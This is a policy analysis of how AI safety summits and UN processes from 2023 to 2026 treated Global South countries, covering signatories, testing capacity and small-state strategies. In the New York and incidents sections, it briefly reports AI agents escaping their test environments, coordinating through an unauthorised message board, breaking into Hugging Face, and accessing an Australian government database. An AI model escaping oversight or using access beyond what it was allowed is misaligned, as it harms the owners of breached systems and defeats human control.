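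News reports give different numbers of countries that signed the declaration, mainly because the list kept growing and some reporters counted organisations as countries. On 21 February, India's technology minister put the total at 88, with 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The longest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), also includes Colombia and has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

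| Region | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 (11%) | 7 (12%) | 12 (13%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 (7%) | 4 (7%) | 13 (14%) |
| Asia, with the Middle East and Türkiye | 11 (39%) | 11 (19%) | 24 (27%) |
| Europe | 9 (32%) | 33 (57%) | 36 (40%) |
| Pacific, with Australia and New Zealand | 1 (4%) | 2 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| United States and Canada | 2 (7%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
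| All countries | 28 | 58 | 90 |

(The Paris column uses the Canadian list. Armenia counts as Asian and Cyprus as European.)

Research ICT Africa reports that 75% of signatories in New Delhi came from the Global South and 35% from the Global North, which adds up to 110%. The 75% figure cannot be right, based on the official list. Even counting Fiji and every signatory in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean as Southern, including Japan and Israel, gives only 50 of 90 countries, or 56%. Leaving out Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and China brings the count to 45, or half, which still includes rich Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia.

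Africa's share has hardly changed since Bletchley, though the number of African signatories quadrupled. Latin America and the Caribbean gained most, doubling their share. Cuba and Trinidad and Tobago were the first Caribbean island states to sign one of these declarations, and Fiji was the first Pacific island state. Barbados did not sign the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the African Union Commission did not sign it either, although they had all signed in Paris.

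Some signatories had little time to influence the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to European delegations on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text apart from what are mostly spelling and grammar corrections. Governments may have negotiated earlier versions, but countries that joined after the summit, such as Costa Rica and Bangladesh, had to accept a finished document. Okolo and Raji made the same criticism of agreements led by rich countries.

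### What they signed

The Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". Its nearest equivalent is a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which names no particular danger. In it, the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

The declaration offers much more on access than the Bletchley declaration did in 2023. The signatories recognise that countries need affordable computing resources and internet connections to develop AI for their own citizens. They also encourage open-source applications and the reuse of successful projects in other places. However, the declaration includes no funding amount or deadline, and it omits the global fund for AI capacity that UN advisers had proposed.

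Sovereignty was one of the main themes in New Delhi. The declaration's signatories promise to respect it, whereas at Bletchley they had accepted only that approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. At the summit, Macron warned countries against becoming mere data mines for foreign companies. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, a pan-African body that promotes digital technology, told Devex that no African country could build the necessary computing power, skills and funding alone. Smart Africa wants countries to share these resources and compete on what they build with them. A government can also invoke sovereignty to avoid questions about its own use of AI, and the declaration does nothing to prevent that.

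The commitments are very light. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of about three pages. The governments merely "take note" of most of the new initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tests and tools that any country can adapt. This suited India, which also favours voluntary measures over a new law in its national guidelines. Bletchley's declaration was not binding either, but its signatories at least set themselves a research agenda on frontier risks. Research ICT Africa called New Delhi's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin", and noted that investment pledges of more than $200 billion overshadowed them.

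Besides catastrophe, the declaration omits human rights, discrimination, privacy, gender and languages, most of which the Paris signatories had named. It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. This time the United States and Britain both signed. No public record shows that India removed the words to win them over, but a text with so little in it gave them few reasons to refuse.

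The companies' promises had more to do with local safety than the governments' did. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which were also voluntary, major AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of performance in many languages. These promises are about deployment, unlike the thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul. A health ministry could use good usage data to see how many people already ask a chatbot about medicines, and in which languages, and so decide what to test. The data's value depends on how much detail companies release, and usage figures alone do not show whether the chatbot's answers were right.

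### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

On 20 February, research groups from several countries launched a network to do some of the testing that safety institutes leave out. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the founding partners as Digital Futures Lab in India, the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. Other organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America have also joined.

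Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, pointed out that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. Like Orembo, Aneja argued that civil society groups can find risks that laboratory tests miss. The network's evidence is meant to reach companies, governments and international bodies.

Aneja announced five projects for the following year:

- **Languages:** tests of how well models work in many languages.
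- **Gender:** a classification of harms to women and other groups, for use in a database of incidents.
- **Purchasing:** guidance for governments that buy AI systems.
- **Methods:** better ways to evaluate AI, beginning with its effects on work in the Global South.
- **Health:** an assessment of whether current AI tools give doctors and other clinicians what they need.

The purchasing project may prove the most useful, because it gives a government with no AI law a way to act on test results.

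Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of an error the language tests need to catch. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A system that translated each word correctly could still miss that she may need urgent care. The task is also large. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Masakhane works on only 50 of Africa's languages.

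Digital Watch's summary of the launch mentions offers, including from Microsoft, to help with tests, incident-reporting tools and infrastructure, but gives no budget for the network. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton raised the problem of extending careful, community-led tests to thousands of languages. A large company is better placed than a charity to pay for that, but it would be paying for tests of its own products. Aneja gave the network a year to start all five projects, so it is too early to judge it by results.

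Two speakers at the launch doubted that good tests would be enough. Amir Banifatemi of the technology services company Cognizant said companies pay "no penalty" for being unsafe, so a bad result may change nothing. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, said other AI safety networks were starting at the same time in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Otherwise, a small group of experts could spend its time attending launches. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called the network "timely but also late". He described the "global north" of AI as two countries and a few companies, which leaves out most rich countries too.

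### A fairer agenda, or a weaker one?

People who welcome the change since Bletchley believe governments corrected an agenda that Britain had chosen for everyone else, and they can point to the people who asked for the change. At the Paris summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI haves and have-nots, in remarks published by the United Nations. Okolo's 2023 list of priorities included internet access, skills and local researchers, and most of them are in the New Delhi text. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told Devex that India had offered a "third way", different from both American freedom for companies and European regulation.

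The opposing view starts from the fact that business and free-market groups also welcomed the shift away from safety. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, praised Vance for a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety issue. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington research group that favours free markets, applauded the rejection of precautionary rules. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that a focus on safety held back competition. Meanwhile, the models were becoming more capable, and the New Delhi declaration set no thresholds for severe risk either.

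Some firms and governments gained from the change, but this does not prove that they caused it. France and India had their own reasons to talk about jobs, energy and access. The government most hostile to safety talk also refused to sign the inclusive text in Paris, which counts against the idea that inclusion was a polite way to drop safety.

The New Delhi summit is harder to defend. It moved attention from preventing harm to getting access to the technology, and so neglected the harms that people in the Global South already face as well as frontier risks such as engineered pathogens. Its declaration doesn't mention wrongful refusals of credit, or even discrimination. Access is a fair demand, but a country that gets AI faster without any means of checking it will also get errors such as mistranslated discharge notes faster.

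Attention to severe risks also fell unevenly. Officials in Washington and London continued testing frontier models, and the American centre was signing new testing agreements less than three months after Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. Most other governments have no such centre, and the summits had been one of the few places where they could hear about severe risks and ask what the testers were finding. Some of that discussion continued in side events. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), an Indian government note, describes a session in New Delhi where ministers and safety experts discussed how developing countries could influence safety standards together, but the declaration included nothing from that session.

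Not everyone from outside the rich countries wanted to move faster, either. "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," Adams told Devex, and asked whose idea of the pace everyone was listening to.

### Whether safety competes with development

Five months before the New Delhi summit, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argued in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety measures can support development, because they prevent losses that poor countries can't easily absorb and build the trust that makes people adopt a technology. Both readings assume instead that a summit has to choose between safety and development.

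Their best example of a loss is Costa Rica, where attackers used ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays, against more than 20 government agencies in 2022. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost around 2.4% of a year's economic output. AI that helps attackers could make such attacks more common. (Another of their figures is wrong somewhere: they put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at both 10% of GDP and $4.12 billion, but the continent's output was well over $2 trillion.)

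Suppose a country spends 0.05% of its output each year on better security, and an attack as bad as Costa Rica's would cost it 2.4%. The spending breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of such an attack by about two percentage points, say from 5% to 3%. Basic measures such as backups and trained staff seem able to achieve that, though nobody can measure the probabilities precisely.

Wiaterek and colleagues' example of trust is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose institutional backing and security they say reassured users. The history only partly supports them. Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, years before it had detailed rules for mobile money, but the operator had to keep customers' funds in trust at a bank. This simple protection, which everyone could understand, did much to reassure users, and extensive rules might have delayed the service. Their third case is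 the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. They blame a failure to consider local risks, but the plant also suffered from corruption allegations and a change of government, so it is weaker evidence.

The argument works best for safety measures that protect a system a country is about to use. If a health ministry checks that a chatbot gets drug names right before launch, it also learns whether the chatbot is worth buying. The argument is weaker for tests of whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. Those tests require scarce specialists, and a poor country might instead spend the money on training nurses or connecting clinics to the internet. It could reasonably leave the tests to richer governments, provided they share the results.

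## Geneva, New York and Bridgetown: July to December 2026

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and much of its discussion of safety concerned whether one country could use another's tests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity in developing countries and AI's environmental footprint. He told the opening session that "safety travels with the technology" if countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Setting the Scene*. Guterres wanted "common baselines for frontier systems" and a pledge that companies would not offer AI to children without safety tests designed for children.

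### Who came to Geneva

Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, welcomed "nearly 4,000 stakeholders". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, gives a lower figure of more than 3,000 participants. They included delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations.

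Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, which is the number of UN members that could attend. By CADE's figures, 163 did and about 30 did not. That attendance is nearly six times the number of countries that signed at Bletchley.

In November, Guterres made the stronger claim, reported by allAfrica, that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true. Ninety countries had signed the New Delhi declaration by the time its list closed, so at most 103 UN members had not. Even without the four signatures added after the summit, that number is only 107. Every UN member could also take part when the General Assembly adopted its two AI resolutions in 2024.

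The figure may come from the UN advisory body's count of 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, though that count doesn't fit easily either. If 111 of the 163 delegations came from those 118 countries, only 52 came from the other 75. That would mean 94% of the countries with no previous involvement went to Geneva, compared with 69% of the countries that had some, a group that includes nearly every rich Western state. This is possible but hard to believe. Guterres could more safely have said that most countries had no part in the main agreements reached outside the UN before late 2024.

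### Compatible rules without a shared definition

The session on safety dealt mainly with interoperability, meaning compatibility between countries' rules and tests. According to Orembo, delegates did not discuss what "safety" meant.

The General Assembly had put compatibility on the dialogue's list of topics a year earlier. The topic also suited a two-day meeting with no binding power, because governments can work on compatibility while each keeps its own definition of safety. Tammsaar told delegates that the objective was "not to eliminate differences" but to understand them and find common ground. Trying to agree on a single definition would probably have set China, whose safety tests cover political speech, against the United States, which had taken "safety" out of its institute's name.

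The drawback is that governments can only make tests compatible if the tests exist. Britain and Japan can compare how they check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but hardly any government has a test for whether a credit-scoring system treats market traders fairly. That subject is therefore left out without anyone deciding to exclude it.

An exchange on the second day, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, came close to this problem. A panellist who works with AI companies argued that evaluation should be standardised across the world, while deployment rules had to be practical and reflect the risks of each country and industry. This division, which resembles a common core with local additions, would leave the countries with the fewest testers to do most of the work on deployment by themselves.

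Three governments from the Global South objected to who was setting the standards. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing them. South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, the evidence about its risks is too.

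The Costa Rican point is the most useful of the three because it explains how the imbalance can continue even if everyone acts in good faith. Costa Rica can have a seat on an expert panel and still have no study of what AI does there. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since 54 countries can't each build one.

Not everyone thought a new definition was necessary. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the safety part of the dialogue, argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already existed.

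### Capacity first

Before the meeting, the organisers spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

Governments that answer "capacity" may be as concerned about safety as campaigners and companies are, because a health ministry needs the capacity to test a chatbot before it can make sure the chatbot is safe. But "capacity" also covers data centres and coding courses, which a government can buy without making anyone safer.

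Guterres told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. The UN advisory body's highest estimate of the funding needed for capacity-building, $1 billion a year, is about 0.2% of that private spending. Guterres planned to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global fund.

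The UN's existing help is scattered. On the second day, officials presented a survey of 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. Most of the work was on tools and research products, and comparatively little was training. A small ministry that wanted its staff trained to evaluate a model would have to search through many offers to find a suitable one.

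The co-chairs later published a summary of the dialogue. CADE identifies its recurring themes as the gap between rich and poor countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, and cooperation. The co-chairs also said it was important to move beyond access to AI, so that developing countries can "develop, shape and govern" it. The summary keeps some of what Pakistan, South Africa and Costa Rica wanted, but presents it as a need for skills and investment. Their complaint was also about authority, since a country can train plenty of testers and still have no say in what the tests are for.

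Experts at a Brookings forum on 23 July disagreed about how much Geneva had achieved. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and noted that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Offers from Shanghai and Washington

Ten days after the Geneva dialogue, China opened its annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the previous year's conference, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries have now signed the agreement to establish it. Officials described the organization as a partnership, rather than an exclusive club, to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". At the 2026 conference, the Chinese government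 released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan whose eight areas include computing, open technology and security.

In 2023, President Xi Jinping wanted governments to discuss a possible international institution within the UN. China is now building its own while still supporting the UN process. The experts at the Brookings forum noted that the signatories were mostly large emerging economies, with few from Africa and none from the West, and described the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a clear commitment. The forum gave their views anonymously, and its organisers are Western research institutes, so their scepticism is not surprising. The small number of African signatories is still awkward for an organisation meant to help the Global South.

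China's more practical offer is its open models. Several speakers at the forum thought these had done more to build other countries' capacity than Chinese diplomacy had. A government can keep using a downloaded model whatever Beijing later decides, though it would need to check how the model handles political questions.

The American offer focuses on trade. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners joined after a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Five of the ten were Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica's first funding round was for three projects of $1 million to $50 million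 each, or at most $150 million in total. The first project is a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

In Geneva, the United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The American government was offering the Global South business and access, but little on common safety rules.

That offer had a credibility problem, because joining a supply chain doesn't prevent the supplier's government from stopping deliveries. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica partners wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had just held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

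Some governments took up more than one of these offers. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its minister complained in Geneva about concentrated infrastructure, and El Salvador joined just before co-chairing the UN dialogue. Taking part in both Pax Silica and the UN dialogue makes sense for a country that needs chips now and wants a say in the rules later.

Neither China's organisation nor Pax Silica gives a health ministry a way to check whether a chatbot works in its patients' language. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, came closest when it invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation skills. The usefulness of that pool will depend on whether outsiders can add their own tests, including ones that Chinese officials dislike.

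### September in New York: who would control a slowdown?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later put the number of leaders who had raised concerns at 135.

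Several events had made frontier AI hard to avoid. In July, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel published an account of the incident just as the Assembly opened. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

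The same month, company heads Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (SpaceX) called for AI development to slow down, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to continue at full speed. President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety.

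As president of the Security Council, France convened a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes knowledge about cyberattacks, pathogens and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Guterres warned the same day that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, although it had reached a narrow agreement with the United States on AI incidents.

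Pakistan, an elected member of the Council, took a position between the two sides. Foreign Minister Mohammad Ishaq Dar said that Pakistan took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, interpret his concern as a fear that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology.

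It is easy to see how that could happen. Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence. Companies that already had such models could go on selling them, while a newcomer in Karachi would have to persuade a licensing body, probably staffed by people from the leading countries, before it could start. The limit would slow everyone's research but also protect the leaders' position. It doesn't help that three of the people asking for a slowdown run companies that are already ahead. (Huang, whose company sells the chips, has an equally plain interest in speed.)

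Almost no developing country is close to training a frontier model, so a limit of this kind would change little for most of them for years. The more immediate danger is losing access to existing models, which happened to foreign users of an Anthropic model in June even though there was no international agreement on pacing. Pakistan's condition would be easier to meet if a slowdown applied first to the leading companies and if outside governments could see the test results that justified it.

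Other governments had different priorities, judging by the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected:

| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Argentina | No regulation in advance; limited liability for companies that use AI agents |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape |
| DR Congo | A capacity fund; a link between AI infrastructure and minerals such as cobalt |
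| India | Each country's right to develop its own models and strategy |
| Nigeria | Against fear of AI; benefits for health, education and farming |
| Pakistan | Takes pacing seriously, provided it does not restrict access |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules; more processing of minerals in Africa |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |

Türkiye and Argentina are both middle-income countries, but Türkiye wanted the most international law and Argentina the least. Nigeria's statement is the most striking, because its government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," though he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war.

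### The Nordic call and the Paris Call

Two groups of governments tried to move faster than the UN. On 21 September, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its supporters want developers to test models before deployment, independent evaluators to check them, and governments to adopt common standards and explore setting up an international institution.

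Much of this was already in the testing plan that ten countries and the EU agreed on at Bletchley, but the possible institution and the size of the group are new. Norway counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which republished a UN report.

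The Paris Call for AI Security came from a summit hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. Unlike the Nordic call, it was signed by AI developers as well as governments. On 20 November the UN counted 17 states and 10 developers as signatories, and three days later Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before selling in a market.

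A condition on market access would make a voluntary text nearly binding, at least for companies that want European customers. A small state could hardly impose it alone. If all the signatories imposed it together, the smaller ones would benefit from the size of the others' markets, but they would also be enforcing principles that France had led the drafting of.

The UN gives only total figures for both calls, with no regional breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the support comes from the Global South. Even if every signatory of the Nordic call except Finland and Norway were a developing country, which is very unlikely, that would be 30 countries, less than a quarter of the 134 in the Group of 77. The Nordic call's 32 signatories are also far fewer than the 90 states that signed the New Delhi text, which contained no warning about frontier models.

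| Initiative | Led by | Government support | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 countries | Help with building and using AI |
| Pax Silica | United States | 24 partners, including the EU | Secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | 32 states and the European Commission | Tests and independent checks of frontier models |
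| Paris Call for AI Security | France | 18 leaders, with 11 from AI companies | Principles for AI security |

None of these has attracted more than about a sixth of the UN's members.

### Who came to Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. No Caribbean state had attended the Bletchley summit three years earlier.

The organisers had expected about 150 people, some of them online. More than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. The UN's advance list included ministers from Norway and Finland, members of the UN scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. So both leading AI powers planned to attend, but neither was sending a head of government.

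The agenda, like that of the UN dialogue, left out military AI. One roundtable dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Her argument is close to Orembo's about deployment risk. It is also an answer to the split in the Geneva submissions between governments that wanted capacity and groups that wanted safety.

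### The proposed risk management framework

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. It would have six parts:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

The envoy, Gill, told reporters beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure, and that it was not a treaty or regulation. Guterres accepted that no single model would suit every country. Comparable evaluations, common terms and lessons from serious accidents would help governments work together, and each government would also need to be able to test whether systems work safely in local conditions.

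The fifth part is about frontier models. The sixth could help with deployment risk if donors pay for local testing as well as equipment. The other four could address either, depending on how the drafters write the details. A "common approach to testing" might mean that all countries use the same questions about pathogens, or that they follow the same method for writing questions in their own languages. Only the second would make much difference to a clinic using a chatbot in Tigrinya.

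The framework also leaves open who would do the independent evaluation. The UN's scientific panel cannot test models, so independent oversight would require either the companies' consent or a law in the countries where they operate, above all the United States. Two months earlier, the US government had told the Security Council that it opposed any drift towards global governance. AFP, in the report carried by The Express Tribune, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading powers compete.

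Guterres was not entirely consistent about the timetable. In the summit speech, Guterres called on states to "develop within the next year" a framework with credible oversight. At the closing press conference, Guterres said the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions". The difference matters because a framework with shared tests and oversight would surely take longer to negotiate than the scientific panel's terms, which took almost a year.

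Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, and governments had not chosen a successor when the summit met. The next UN dialogue, in May 2027, coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact that could end the dialogue. Switzerland will host another AI summit in Geneva in June, and Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global AI principles and standards. The same few officials will have to divide their attention between the framework and all of these.

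### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity instead of a negotiated text, which the organisers had not planned to produce. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

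A text that isn't negotiated has some advantages for a small host. Nobody could remove words from it to secure an American signature, or delay it over minor wording. The disadvantage is that no government has accepted any obligation under it. The New Delhi declaration committed governments to almost as little, but at least 90 of them had signed it.

According to Mottley, participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South. They proposed that governments, businesses and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.

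A shared pool would be useful, though computing power is a small part of what local testing costs. The health ministry's test described earlier involves 30,000 answers in each of two languages and about 2,000 hours of grading. If each answer takes 500 tokens, an open model would have to produce 30 million tokens. A server with eight GPUs that generates 1,000 tokens a second would finish in a little over eight hours. A region that received the chips but no money for graders could generate the answers but couldn't determine how many were dangerous.

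The summit could also satisfy supporters of the frontier agenda. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said it had heeded the Nordic call. According to the ministry, the main message combined human-centred, well-governed AI with a fairer distribution of benefits. Because there was no agreed text, Finland could stress control and Barbados capacity without either misrepresenting the summit.

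### Did the year's incidents change governments' minds?

In 2023, critics could call loss of control speculative. By the autumn of 2026, agents had escaped from a test and attacked a company, and an agent whose developer was on the other side of the world had accessed Australian government records. This happened even though Australia belongs to the network of safety institutes, so countries with no institute had good reason to worry.

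Such a country would also find it harder to respond. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so at least three-quarters of them have no team. An attack by an AI agent might go unnoticed there for a long time.

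Yet the September speeches show little sign of a general move towards the frontier definition. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, no government mentions the Hugging Face break-in or the Australian database. Bangladesh and DR Congo talked about unequal access, much as Southern governments had in New Delhi before these incidents. Nigeria seems to have moved further from the language it signed at Bletchley. These are short extracts from long speeches, and a leader may worry about a risk without mentioning it in New York, but if the incidents had changed many minds, the extracts would probably show more evidence of it.

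Pakistan offers the strongest evidence of a change in position. In July its delegate complained about who was writing the standards. In September its foreign minister took the idea of slowing frontier AI seriously, though with a condition about access. But the September speech was at a Security Council meeting called to discuss frontier risk, where ignoring the subject would have been odd. The condition also restates the July complaint.

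The Bridgetown participants went further than most of the September speakers by supporting human control of frontier models. However, they had chosen to attend a safety summit, and they also asked for computing power and institutions. Some Southern governments now seem to count frontier risk among their own problems, but there is much less evidence that they accept it as the definition of AI safety.

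In Bridgetown, someone asked Mottley whether a frontier company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said it should. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. After such an attack, a safety institute would want to know why the agent ignored its limits and how to stop the next one. A Barbadian government would want to know that too, but its first problem would be the customers who could not get at their money, and testing the model would not settle who would compensate them.

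## What small states have tried, and what each approach achieved

Mottley wants frontier companies to pay when their agents do damage in Barbados, but her government has no obvious way to make them. The country has about 280,000 people and no frontier company, and it isn't part of the network of safety institutes. Other small states were in much the same position when they first sought influence over AI policy, and they started by sharing what they knew.

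### Expertise and the Forum of Small States

Singapore helped to set up the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992. It is an informal group, now with 108 countries, which is more than half of the UN's members. Singapore added a digital branch in October 2022, and two years later compiled its members' advice with Rwanda in IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024). (IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singaporean regulator that also ran the red-teaming challenge on bias.)

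One country is meant to work out how to do something so that the others can copy it cheaply. Officials who have trained together may also start to take similar positions, and 108 governments that agreed would have a majority in the General Assembly.

When Singapore asked the members what held them back, they named small domestic markets and shortages of funding, data and skilled people. Twenty-four countries then contributed to the guide, including Denmark, Lesotho, Suriname and Timor-Leste.

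The most useful part of the guide for safety is on testing. Singapore provides two open-source toolkits, AI Verify for older kinds of AI and Project Moonshot for generative AI. Moonshot combines a library of ready-made tests with tools for red-teaming. A health ministry with one or two programmers could load questions in its own language and run them on several models, but it would still have to write the questions and pay people to grade the answers.

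The guide also suggests starting with laws a country already has. New Zealand's privacy commissioner did this in 2023 by explaining how the Privacy Act applies at each stage of building and using an AI system. This required no new law or regulator, but the approach only helps where someone enforces the existing law.

*Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states* (The New Times, May 2024) described a plan for a guide to the secure design and evaluation of AI systems. By September, the guide's title no longer included "governance", and only one of its four main chapters was about trust. The other three covered skills and infrastructure, the use of AI in industry and government, and partnerships. This probably reflects what the members asked for, since governments also put capacity first in the run-up to the Geneva dialogue two years later.

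By the time the guide came out, officials and diplomats from more than 25 countries had taken Singapore's one-week courses. That is a real but modest result. It is hard to name a summit text or safety test that changed because of the forum. Its members range from Switzerland to Libya and do not negotiate as a bloc.

Singapore's influence is easier to see. It has been in the inner group since the Bletchley summit and led the safety institutes' joint test in ten languages. In a New Delhi session summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the minister Josephine Teo compared AI rules with those for the A380, a very large airliner. Researchers had to test the turbulence it leaves before anyone could decide how far behind it other aircraft should fly. A country that has done that kind of testing has knowledge other governments need. But Singapore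 is also one of the richest countries per person, and although Lesotho can copy its toolkit, it can't afford to spend as much on staff.

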